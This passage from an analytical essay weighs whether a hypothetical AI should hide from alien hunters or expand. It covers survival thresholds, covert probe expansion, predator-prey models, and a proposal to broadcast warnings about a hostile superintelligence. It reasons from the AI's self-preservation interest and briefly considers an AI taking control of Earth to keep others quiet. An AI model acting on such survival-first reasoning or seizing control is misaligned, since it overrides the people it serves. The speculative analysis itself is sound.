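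But the gap between the best and worst of everything else is also 2*B*, so *M* may be only slightly larger than the gain from expanding. An AI could therefore prefer any outcome in which it survives to any in which it dies, and still risk its survival for a good enough chance of a large gain. Changkun gets hiding to win by also assuming that *M* is very large. If there is no limit to what else the AI could gain, no finite *M* satisfies the axiom. The AI could instead refuse to trade any chance of survival for anything else, but few people live like that. Most accept a small risk of death when they drive to a restaurant.

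### Vast losses at tiny probabilities

An AI that hides from a four-in-a-million danger may seem to be giving a remote possibility too much weight. Philosophers call the general problem Pascal's mugging. A stranger threatens to kill a trillion people by magic unless a passer-by hands over his wallet. The passer-by doesn't believe him, but a trillion deaths multiplied by even a tiny chance that the threat is real may outweigh the wallet. If they don't, the stranger can name a bigger number. Most people conclude that something is wrong with the reasoning. Likewise, anyone who wants an AI to hide can get that result at any level of danger by making *M* bigger.

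The objection is weak when the danger is around 10 per cent, because it is reasonable to worry about a one-in-ten chance of destruction. It matters when an AI has good evidence that hunters are very unlikely but still hides.

Such an AI could ignore any danger below a cut-off, such as one in a million. However, whether it ignores a given danger would then depend on how it divides up time. A risk of one in 10 billion per year is far below the cut-off, but over a billion years it adds up to nearly 10 per cent.

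I think it is better to count the vast losses on both sides. The derivation above assumed that *b*, the danger unrelated to detection, was the same whether the AI hid or expanded. But an AI that stays at one star could die in a single accident or war that a more widely spread AI would survive. If staying at home adds *x* to the danger, hiding is better when

(*D* − *d*) × *r* − *x* > (*G* + *C*) / *M*.

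As *M* grows, the right-hand side shrinks towards zero, and the AI should choose whichever policy gives it the better chance of survival. Suppose hunters make expanding riskier by one in 10,000, while staying at one star makes hiding riskier by one in 1,000. An AI that cared only about survival should then expand, and a larger *M* would strengthen the case. Nobody can estimate either risk that precisely, so an enormous *M* doesn't automatically favour hiding.

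### What waiting costs

An AI could hide for a while and expand later, instead of expanding now or hiding forever. It would lose very little by waiting unless rivals are expanding too.

The longer an AI waits to expand, the fewer galaxies it can reach, because the expansion of the universe is accelerating. The farthest galaxies it could still reach are now at a redshift (the stretching of a galaxy's light by cosmic expansion) of about 1.8, according to the *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025). Most of the galaxies in the Hubble Deep Field image are already beyond that limit, so nothing that leaves here today will ever get to them, even at the speed of light.

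Ord calls the region still within reach the "affectable universe". It extends 16.5 billion light years in every direction and contains about 20 billion galaxies. About three of them move out of reach each year, which is one part in five billion of the total volume.

| Delay | Share of those galaxies still within reach |
|---|---|
| 1 million years | 99.98% |
| 10 million years | 99.8% |
| 100 million years | 98% |
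| 1 billion years | 80% |
| 10 billion years | 20% |

The percentages are much the same for any speed between 2 and 100 per cent of the speed of light. They assume that cosmic expansion keeps accelerating as the standard model predicts. Ord (2020) argues in *The precipice* that losing whole galaxies every year does not justify a desperate rush, because what matters is the share lost, which is tiny.

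The linear AI should therefore wait a million years if doing so would lower its chance of destruction by more than about 0.02 percentage points, even though it would rather face a large danger than stay at home forever. If it learned nothing and grew no stronger while waiting, it would lose the galaxies without becoming any safer.

Speed matters much more than an early start. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, calculate that probes leaving Earth at half the speed of light could reach about 116 million galaxies, while probes leaving at 99 per cent could reach about 4.1 billion, some 35 times as many. It would therefore be well worth spending a million years developing faster probes.

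The launch need not take long. In Armstrong and Sandberg's plan, machines take Mercury apart and turn it into a swarm of solar collectors. They start with one square kilometre of solar panels and use the power from each batch of collectors to build more, so the work takes only about 31 years. The swarm then launches probes directly at every reachable galaxy. If each probe carries a 30-gram device that can copy itself on arrival, the most energy-intensive version of the plan uses about six hours of the Sun's output. With 500-tonne devices, it uses about 11,400 years of the Sun's output, which is still negligible next to the times in the table.

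The authors consider their assumptions about rocket efficiency and intergalactic dust the weakest part of the design. Ten times as many large dust particles as they assume would make it hard to get beyond the Local Group, the few dozen galaxies bound to our own by gravity. An AI confined to these galaxies would lose almost nothing by waiting, since they will stay within reach.

The AI might also worry about the starlight wasted while it waits. According to Ord, less than 0.1 per cent of the mass of stars will ever leave them as light, whereas matter falling into a black hole can release 5.7 per cent of its mass as energy. If the AI learned to use that energy, it could let the stars burn for a long time without losing much.

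Some AIs might even prefer to delay. *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, by Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković, suggests that a civilization that wants to do as much computing as possible should sleep until the universe is much colder. Erasing a bit of information takes less energy at lower temperatures, and the paper estimates that waiting could multiply the total computing by up to 10³⁰. Other researchers dispute this. Even if the paper is right, the AI would need to secure matter before cosmic expansion carried it out of reach, so it could delay the computing for much longer than the launch.

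An AI loses far more by waiting if somebody else is expanding. Suppose rivals surround us a billion light years away and approach at 0.9*c*. If the AI sets out now at the same speed, it meets them halfway and gets everything within 500 million light years. If it waits 100 million years, they meet at 455 million light years, and it loses about a quarter of the volume, compared with 2 per cent if there were no rivals.

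In *Space races*, Sandberg (2018) finds that when two groups of the same species race to settle the universe and can see what the other is doing, the group with more resources shuts the other out completely. An AI that stays small will have fewer resources. But Sandberg also finds that expanding slowly nearby and then using the resources gained to go far and fast works well, so even a race does not require launching long-distance probes at once.

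A latecomer could also find itself surrounded. A commenter on the forum post *To reduce astronomical waste* points out that earlier arrivals might stop it from sending probes through their territory. The commenter adds that someone who knows others are working on better probes might launch early and copy the improvements later.

### Expanding quietly

An AI could also spread without building anything conspicuous. In *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, Sergey Ivliev imagines a civilization sending one 10-kilogram probe to each of the roughly 10,000 stars within 100 light years. If it launched one a year at 1 per cent of the speed of light, the launches would take 10,000 years and the longest journey another 10,000. Probes at that speed could cross the galaxy in about ten million years.

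Launching the probes would take little energy. By Armstrong and Sandberg's figures for a fission rocket, a 10-kilogram probe would need about 3 kilograms of extra mass at launch to brake on arrival. Launching all 10,000 would take about as much energy as humanity now uses in eight hours, if no energy were wasted. At a tenth of the speed of light, each probe would weigh about 125 kilograms at launch and take nearly a thousand times as much energy.

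Ivliev thinks that such probes are worth sending as insurance whenever

*p* × *V* > *c*,

where *p* is now the chance per billion years of a catastrophe that would end a civilization confined to one place, *V* is the value of its survival, and *c* is the cost of the probes. Since *c* is so small, almost any civilization that cares about its future should send some.

The condition leaves out hunters. For an AI that fears them, the main risk of sending a probe is that somebody finds it and traces it back. An AI that mostly wants to survive should send backups if the chance of a local catastrophe that the backups would survive exceeds the added chance that they lead a hunter to destroy everything. Suppose the chance of such a catastrophe is 1 per cent, the chance of a hunter is 10 per cent, the probes add 1 percentage point to the chance of detection, and strikes succeed 70 per cent of the time.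 The probes then add only 0.07 percentage points to the danger, so they are well worth sending. If they added 50 percentage points to the chance of detection, they would add 3.5 percentage points to the danger, and the AI should keep them at home.

The risk of probes revealing the AI depends on how many it sends. A small probe is hard to see from a distance but much easier to notice on arrival. If hunters kept an outpost within 100 light years of every star, an AI that sent probes to every star within that distance would send one straight to an outpost. If it chose ten of the 10,000 stars in that range at random, the chance of hitting the outpost would be only one in 1,000, and ten backups would protect it against most local disasters.

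Ivliev also describes probes that each build two or three more on arrival, which could produce between a million and a billion outposts within a few million years. That would make meeting hunters far more likely, and copies whose aims had drifted could become rivals too. Ivliev proposes strict limits on copying, with regular checks and a way to shut down each outpost. Armstrong and Sandberg reduce the problem by sending probes directly to distant targets, so only two or three generations separate the first machines from the last.

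Backups give a linear AI very little of what it wants, because it needs to use the stars, not just visit them, though it could claim them first and build later. Armstrong and Sandberg think taking over the cosmos discreetly would be only slightly harder than doing so openly. Probes in a galaxy could build around a single star, or put small collectors on planets in a dozen systems, and use the power to reach every other star. But Armstrong and Sandberg judge discretion by whether humans would notice, and a hunter with better instruments might well spot a star surrounded by collectors.

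The AI may not need even one Dyson sphere to start expanding. In Armstrong and Sandberg's slowest plan, probes leave at half the speed of light for all 116 million galaxies within their range. If the AI used only as much power as humanity does now, launching them all would take about 360 million years. But they estimate that aiming at clusters of galaxies and spreading out from there could cut the energy by a factor of 100 to 1,000, which would shorten the time to between 360,000 and 3.6 million years. During that delay, less than 0.1 per cent of the reachable galaxies would move out of reach. Each launch would still use about a year and a half of the AI's energy supply, so the AI would have to avoid releasing the waste heat in a bright flash.

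Ord describes how an expanding civilization could stay hidden from everyone outside its territory. It would delay visible work in each galaxy until light from that work could no longer travel beyond the region it was going to settle. The wait after arrival would be nearly the same in every galaxy, including the one where it started. A civilization expanding at 99 per cent of the speed of light will eventually reach 99 per cent as far as light leaving today, so it must wait at home until the range of newly emitted light has shrunk by 1 per cent. That takes about 165 million years. At 0.9*c*, the wait is about 1.8 billion years. A patient civilization that can use more than starlight may lose little by waiting.

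Stuart Armstrong's forum post *Hidden universal expansion* suggests that an expander might hide for a much shorter time, to keep others from fleeing. Given a century's warning, a civilization like ours might rush to build advanced AI, surround the Sun with solar collectors and launch escape ships that the expander could never catch. Over billions of years, those who escaped might develop weapons against it. So the expander might delay its visible projects by years or decades, until it had surrounded everyone nearby.

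A commenter objects that speed matters more than stealth, since anyone who wants to colonize the universe should already be doing so as fast as possible, whether or not that warns others. Another notes that a very fast expander would give few observers any warning, because its machines arrive soon after its light. Slower expanders have more to gain from hiding but must hide for longer.

Unlike Armstrong's expander, a young AI fears destruction more than runaways. It needs to stay hidden only until it has spread too far for anyone to destroy. At a tenth of the speed of light, it could have small outposts up to 1,000 light years away within about 10,000 years, in a region with millions of stars. By Ord's figures, it would lose about two millionths of the reachable universe by waiting that long before building anything conspicuous. Even an AI that wants every star should accept that loss, provided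 the outposts are unlikely to attract hunters before they are spread widely enough to protect it.

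## When does continued caution defeat its own purpose?

Caution defeats its own purpose when an AI waits for reassurance that can never come, or when staying small is more dangerous than growing. This could happen in five ways. The AI might have no condition under which it would stop hiding. Hunters might die out once everyone hides, leaving nothing to hide from. The AI might fail to keep its copies, or other AIs on Earth, quiet. Bolder civilizations might take the territory it leaves alone. An unseen power might punish hiding instead of expansion.

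### Waiting with no end

A silent sky is just as likely with perfectly hidden rivals as with no rivals, so further silence doesn't change the relative odds of the two. An AI that plans to hide until silence rules out perfectly hidden rivals will therefore hide forever.

Other kinds of waiting can still pay. An observation is worth waiting for only if some possible result would change what the AI does. Averaged over the possible results,

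value of information = value of the best choice after seeing the result − value of the best choice without it.

Take the AI that already has 99 per cent of its maximum at home. Score the maximum as 1, staying at home as 0.99 and destruction as 0. With the earlier figures for detection and strikes, it should hide if the chance of a hunter is above 2.9 per cent. Suppose it puts that chance at 5 per cent, and so hides. It now considers a survey that would reveal a hunter, if there is one, with probability *d*, and that gives no false alarms. If the survey finds nothing, the chance of a hunter falls to

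0.05 × (1 − *d*) / (1 − 0.05 × *d*).

| Chance that the survey reveals a hunter | Chance of a hunter if it finds nothing | Best choice then | Value of the survey, as a share of the gain from safe expansion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | hide | 0 |
| 20% | 4.0% | hide | 0 |
| 60% | 2.1% | expand | 27% |
| 80% | 1.0% | expand | 61% |
| 100% | 0 | expand | 95% |

The survey is useless unless it has more than a 44 per cent chance of revealing a hunter, because otherwise the AI would hide regardless of the result.

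Several weak surveys can be useful together. If three surveys each have a 20 per cent chance of detecting a hunter, and they fail independently, there is a 49 per cent chance that at least one will detect it. But a hunter that gives off too little heat for one infrared survey to detect will escape the next hundred as well. The AI can work out before the first survey that if more than 56 per cent of the danger comes from such hunters, no number of infrared surveys will change its mind.

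The AI that values survival a million times more than expansion would need a much more sensitive survey. If it started with a 5 per cent probability that a hunter exists, the survey would need about a 99.995 per cent chance of revealing one that was there. No realistic search is that good, so in practice no survey will lead this AI to stop hiding.

The most useful searches, such as looking for artificial dust in lunar soil, work even against a rival who can fool telescopes. The AI could also build a conspicuous decoy around another star and watch whether anyone destroys it. In Changkun's simulation of civilizations that reason and grow, those that hid had learned to do so by watching others die. Their median estimate of the chance that being found leads to a fatal strike was 13 per cent, while those still broadcasting kept their initial estimate of 0.5 per cent. An AI that sees no sign of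 other civilizations has none to learn from, but it could learn from what happens to a decoy.

If a hunter within 1,000 light years would have an 80 per cent chance of attacking the decoy, a decoy that survived for a little over 2,000 years would lower the probability that such a hunter exists from 5 to 1 per cent. The AI would lose almost nothing by waiting that long unless rivals are expanding. But the decoy would have to resemble the AI's planned project, since a hunter that searches for waste heat might ignore a radio beacon. A clever hunter might also leave the decoy alone and look for its builder.

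Waiting can be worthwhile even without new information if the AI uses the time to become harder to destroy. Suppose hidden outposts cut the chance that a strike destroys it from 70 to 10 per cent. The break-even chance of a hunter then rises from 2.9 to 20 per cent, so an AI that put the chance of a hunter at 5 per cent could expand.

### A choice with no way back

Defenders of caution can reply that a hidden AI can always reveal itself later, but once it does, it cannot call back the light it has sent out. This argument is serious and applies even to an AI that would expand if it had to decide today.

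Suppose the same AI puts the chance of a hunter at only 2 per cent. Expanding now is worth 0.993 on average, slightly more than the 0.99 from hiding forever. But if the AI waits to decide until after the survey, which has an 80 per cent chance of revealing any hunter, the average rises to 0.998. Waiting is best because it lets the AI avoid most of the cases where expanding would kill it.

The argument supports waiting for a result, though, and the AI gains nothing by keeping its options open if no result is coming. Hiding also has permanent consequences, because a rival that settles the neighbouring galaxies while the AI waits will probably keep them.

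### Hunters without prey

A hunter has to keep its telescopes, outposts and weapons working, perhaps for millions of years between targets. If it relies on resources taken from its victims to do this, it will run out of resources in a galaxy where everyone hides. Expansion would then become safe again.

A small model shows what happens next. Let *x* be the share of ordinary civilizations that expand and *H* the number of hunters. In each period, a hunter spends *c* on upkeep and gains *kx* from its prey. A civilization gains *g* by expanding and loses *LH* on average to hunters. If each way of life spreads in proportion to its advantage, then

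change in *x* = *x*(1 − *x*)(*g* − *LH*)

change in *H* = *H*(*kx* − *c*).

Both numbers hold steady when

*x* = *c*/*k* and *H* = *g*/*L*.

For example, if a hunter in a galaxy where every civilization expands would gain 100 times the resources it uses, then 1 per cent of civilizations expand at the balance where hunters just break even.

Away from the balance, the numbers of hunters and expanders cycle. When hunters are common, expanding is a mistake and civilizations stop doing it. The hunters then can't meet their upkeep, so their numbers fall. Civilizations aren't told of this decline, but a few newcomers who don't know the danger expand and survive, and others follow. With prey available again, the hunters recover. In this simple version, the cycle repeats forever. If expanders also compete with one another, so that each gains less as more expand, the swings shrink and the galaxy settles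 into a mixture with the same share, *c*/*k*, expanding.

*Predator-Prey Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes* finds much the same for probes spread over 500 stars. When each star can support only a limited number of prey, the populations rise and fall in cycles of about nine million years, which fade until the mix of predators and prey is steady. This takes 200 to 400 million years if few probes travel between the stars.

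If the galaxy held 1,000 civilizations, about ten would be expanding at the balance. Our searches could easily miss ten Dyson spheres. They would be less likely to miss the effects of a long shortage of hunters, because an expander might need only about 10,000 years to escape them.

Predators that start late might never catch up with their prey. *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (2011) considers probes that mutate and prey on the rest of an expanding fleet. Like their prey, the predators must stop at stars to copy themselves, so they are no faster. If they stop less often, they may overtake the prey in one direction, but not in all directions at once.

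Suppose that hunters run short every ten million years, and that each shortage gives one expander a 1 per cent chance of getting away for good. The chance that nobody has escaped in five billion years is

0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.007.

Human searches cover less than a century, so they might have fallen in a quiet part of the cycle. Even then, a civilization that had escaped and filled the galaxy would be visible.

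This counts against hunters that live off their prey, but some hunters may not need prey. A hunter could live on a little starlight and sleep between attacks. If *c* is zero in the model, hunters never decline and expansion dies out. Changkun's simulation of natural selection effectively includes this assumption, since a fixed share of its civilizations stays hostile whether or not hunting benefits them.

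The AI could also kill out of fear. *Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox* (2025) considers civilizations that travel so close to the speed of light that a year outside lasts less than an hour on board. To them, dangerous rivals could appear almost overnight, so they would have a strong motive to hide or to send out Berserkers, probes that destroy possible enemies preemptively.

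Predators that can live without prey aren't enough to keep a galaxy silent, however. In *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes*, predators can also copy themselves from ordinary raw materials, faster than they break down. They wipe out the original probes and keep multiplying, so the galaxy ends up just as full of machines. To keep it silent, predators would have to survive without prey and still choose not to multiply for billions of years. A small network under tight control might manage this. Caution remains reasonable against such predators, but they would have to control their own copies as strictly as any hider.

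### Keeping everyone quiet

An AI gains little from hiding perfectly if somebody next to it builds a Dyson sphere. Let *b* be the chance that a copy, a descendant or another AI on Earth reveals their location anyway. Hiding then gives only 1 − *b* times as much protection, so the break-even chance of a hunter rises by a factor of 1/(1 − *b*). If *b* is 90 per cent, an AI whose break-even chance was 2.9 per cent should hide only if the chance of a hunter is above 29 per cent. This assumes that the others don't reduce what the AI could gain from expanding.

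Keeping *b* low for long requires extraordinary discipline. For ten independent agents to have a 90 per cent chance of all staying quiet for a million years, each can have only about a one-in-a-million chance of breaking cover per century.

*Predator-Prey Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes* makes a similar point about a galactic ban on self-copying probes. A ban would require civilizations to be united, and humanity repeatedly shows that they may not be. With advanced enough technology, a few individuals could launch a fleet of probes against everyone else's wishes.

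Distance makes enforcement harder still. Forethought's *a nightwatchman on every probe* describes the same difficulty in a different task, stopping probes from seizing resources that belong to others. It argues that a distant capital could not punish violations after the event, so enforcement must be present in every inhabited star system to prevent them. It also says enforcement must be completely reliable, which nobody can achieve today, though backups, error correction and mathematically verified software might help.

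The remote shutdown proposed in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* would be slow. If an outpost is 100 light years away, news of trouble takes a century to arrive and the shutdown order takes another century to go back. By then, machines that left the outpost at a tenth of the speed of light would be 20 light years further on. An automatic switch inside each probe would act sooner but could fail dangerously. *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes* warns that if a probe stops gathering resources when it no longer recognizes its own kind, one copying error could affect both functions, and the result might be a probe that feeds only on the originals.

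On Earth, the AI would have to stop people and other AIs from building anything conspicuous. That might mean taking control of the planet, which would be risky to attempt. If the AI also turned off the radars and transmitters, a watcher would see a noisy planet go quiet, which Kent thought would arouse suspicion.

These problems are smallest for a single AI at one site with no rivals. But such an AI has no backups, so one accident could destroy it. If it adds outposts for safety, it has to keep each of them quiet too.

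### Living among bolder neighbours

Suppose 99 civilizations out of 100 hide, each at a single star, and the other one expands to a million stars. That one civilization holds 99.99 per cent of the occupied stars. An AI that hides because most civilizations hide would be counting civilizations when it should count the stars they occupy, because the civilization that eventually reaches it will almost certainly be one that expanded.

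The AI would also meet that civilization from a weak position. Suppose a tenth of civilizations are hostile and strike anyone, and the rest strike as often as in Changkun's simulation with growth. A civilization equal in size to its finder then has about an 11 per cent chance of being attacked. The chance is 64 per cent for one two to five times smaller and 71 per cent for one more than five times smaller. A civilization in the smallest group must be about 6.5 times harder to find than an equal to face as few attacks. Strikes against it are also more likely to succeed.

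A well-hidden AI could easily be 6.5 times harder to find with a telescope. If its neighbours only look for Dyson spheres from a distance, it may be right to stay small. But staying small doesn't help against machines that visit every star.

The damage also depends on how early the AI stops hiding. If it pauses for 10,000 years in an empty region, it can still recover almost everything it missed. But if it stays small until an expanding rival is nearby, it will have lost the time it needed to prepare.

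### Unseen parties that punish any choice

The unseen parties discussed so far all punish visibility, but others might reward it or punish something else. Dam, a computer scientist at the University of Utah, worked out how much this possibility matters for an agent that has found a neighbour and must choose whether to strike it, collaborate with it or do neither.

The agent wants to survive for as long as possible. It may know everything about the neighbour, but it can never be certain that it has found everyone else. Dam compares any two of the three courses, leaving out any that the agent knows would destroy it. Let *m* be the number of extra steps the better course gives if no unseen agent acts, *a* the chance of surviving a step in which nobody attacks, and *n* the number of steps after the first. For *n* of at least two, the course stays better under every belief about the unseen agents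 as long as the chance that one of them acts is no more than

*m* / (*m* + *a*(*n* − 1)).

Above this limit, the other course is better under at least one belief about what they would do. They could act by attacking the agent, helping it, or striking its neighbour.

In Dam's example of a neighbour certain to keep attacking, each of its attacks succeeds 99 per cent of the time. The agent also has a 10 per cent chance of dying from some other cause in each step, so *a* is 0.9. Over two later steps, or three in all, it can expect to be alive at the start of 2.63 steps if it strikes and 1.91 if it does neither. The difference is 0.722 before rounding, so the limit is

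0.722 / (0.722 + 0.9) ≈ 0.445.

The limit allows even for a stranger that would destroy the neighbour anyway, then kill the agent if it had struck and protect it if it had done neither. Such a stranger could always take away more than *m*, so the limit is below one half for every course.

Over 200 later steps, the limit falls to 0.039. Striking the aggressor gains the agent only about seven steps, because something else will probably kill the agent soon afterwards, whereas a powerful protector could keep it alive for nearly all 200. If the agent could rule out such help, the limit would be about 0.47 over either six or 200 steps. The six-step limit would also rise, from 0.398 to 0.768, if every unseen agent were too far away for its reply to arrive before the fifth step, but the agent can't know that nobody is closer.

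Dam's results don't favour any of the three courses, including passivity, because the limit for doing neither also falls towards zero over long periods. An agent with good reasons for a particular belief about the unseen can still act on that belief, but it can't claim that what it knows about its neighbour settles the matter.

Dam doesn't analyse hiding or expansion, so applying the lesson to them is an extension. An AI under a silent sky hasn't found a neighbour to strike, and it is choosing between hiding and expanding. But its case for hiding depends even more heavily on unseen parties. If none of them will ever act, hiding gives it no protection. To justify hiding, the AI has to believe that they are more likely to destroy it for expanding than for hiding. Chao Yu, whose 2015 argument Dam discusses, needed the same belief to conclude from the risk of unseen observers that civilizations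 should conceal themselves.

A small chance of being destroyed for hiding can make expansion the better choice. The AI with 99 per cent of its maximum value at home and a 5 per cent chance of a hunter faces a 1.75 per cent chance of destruction if it expands. Hiding is better if it is completely safe. If hiding carries a 1 per cent chance of destruction, expanding is better, with an average value of 0.983 against 0.980.

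Some unseen parties might judge an AI by how it treats its creators. *Mitigating the damage from unaligned ASI by cooperating with aliens* proposes that humanity tell other civilizations that, if it builds a superintelligence that shares its values, that machine will "defect" against any other that doesn't share the values of the civilization that made it. A superintelligence that expected others to follow such a rule would have reason to treat its creators well, whether or not it was visible.

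Anyone who wants to punish a hidden AI must first find it, whereas an AI that builds around the Sun may expose itself to everyone in the galaxy with a good telescope. Where distant strangers are concerned, being visible therefore seems more dangerous than hiding. Hiding loses this advantage if the strangers already have a probe in the Solar System or are going to visit every star.

### Silence as a restraint on dangerous AIs

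Endless uncertainty may be useful to the people who have to live with an AI, even if it is bad for the AI. In *Warning Aliens About the Dangerous AI We Might Create*, posted in November 2025, James Miller and Alexey Turchin propose that humanity broadcast a warning that Earth may soon produce a hostile superintelligence. Such an AI might spread fastest by radio, sending other civilizations a program that takes over their computers. The warning would tell them not to run or build anything based on a signal from Earth.

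The AI would then have to send ships. If they travelled to the Andromeda galaxy, 2.5 million light years away, at 90 per cent of the speed of light, the warning would reach anyone there about 280,000 years before the ships did. Slower expansion would make a takeover on Earth less attractive. The warning would also ask its recipients to treat an AI better if it had treated its creators well.

Miller and Turchin hope this would help create a "reverse dark forest", in which civilizations stay mostly silent to keep dangerous AIs unsure who is watching. An AI couldn't rule out watchers in Andromeda until light had gone there and back, which takes five million years, so it would have a reason to spare humanity until then.

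One commenter on *Warning Aliens About the Dangerous AI We Might Create* objects that few aliens would be advanced enough to receive the message and still naive enough to need it, since that stage might last only a couple of centuries. The reply is that the chance is very small, but the message would take few resources to send and the stakes are enormous. Another commenter asks how large a transmitter and receiver would have to be for a message to reach Andromeda. The reply is that advanced civilizations presumably have bigger receivers, but nobody in the discussion provides a calculation.

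Others worry that a broadcast would invite an attack. Miller and Turchin answer that anyone able to harm Earth can already tell from its atmosphere that it has life, and that humanity will probably have a superintelligence of its own before a reply arrives. The first point is reasonable for attackers that target any living planet, but not for those that wait for signs of technology. And the superintelligence wouldn't help humanity if it were the hostile one in the warning.

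A warning might also make the AI hurry. If its future victims are preparing to resist, it has a reason to set out before they are ready. The proposal relies on slower expansion to make a takeover less tempting, but whether it does depends on what the AI wants. An AI that could multiply its resources two billion times wouldn't be put off by losing half of them. The proposal is more likely to restrain an AI that already has most of what it wants.

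Uncertainty about hidden rivals could also lead careful AIs to stay small while reckless ones ignore the risk and take the territory. And an AI can take possible watchers seriously without hiding from them. If they judge it by how it treats its creators, it can treat humanity well and expand openly.
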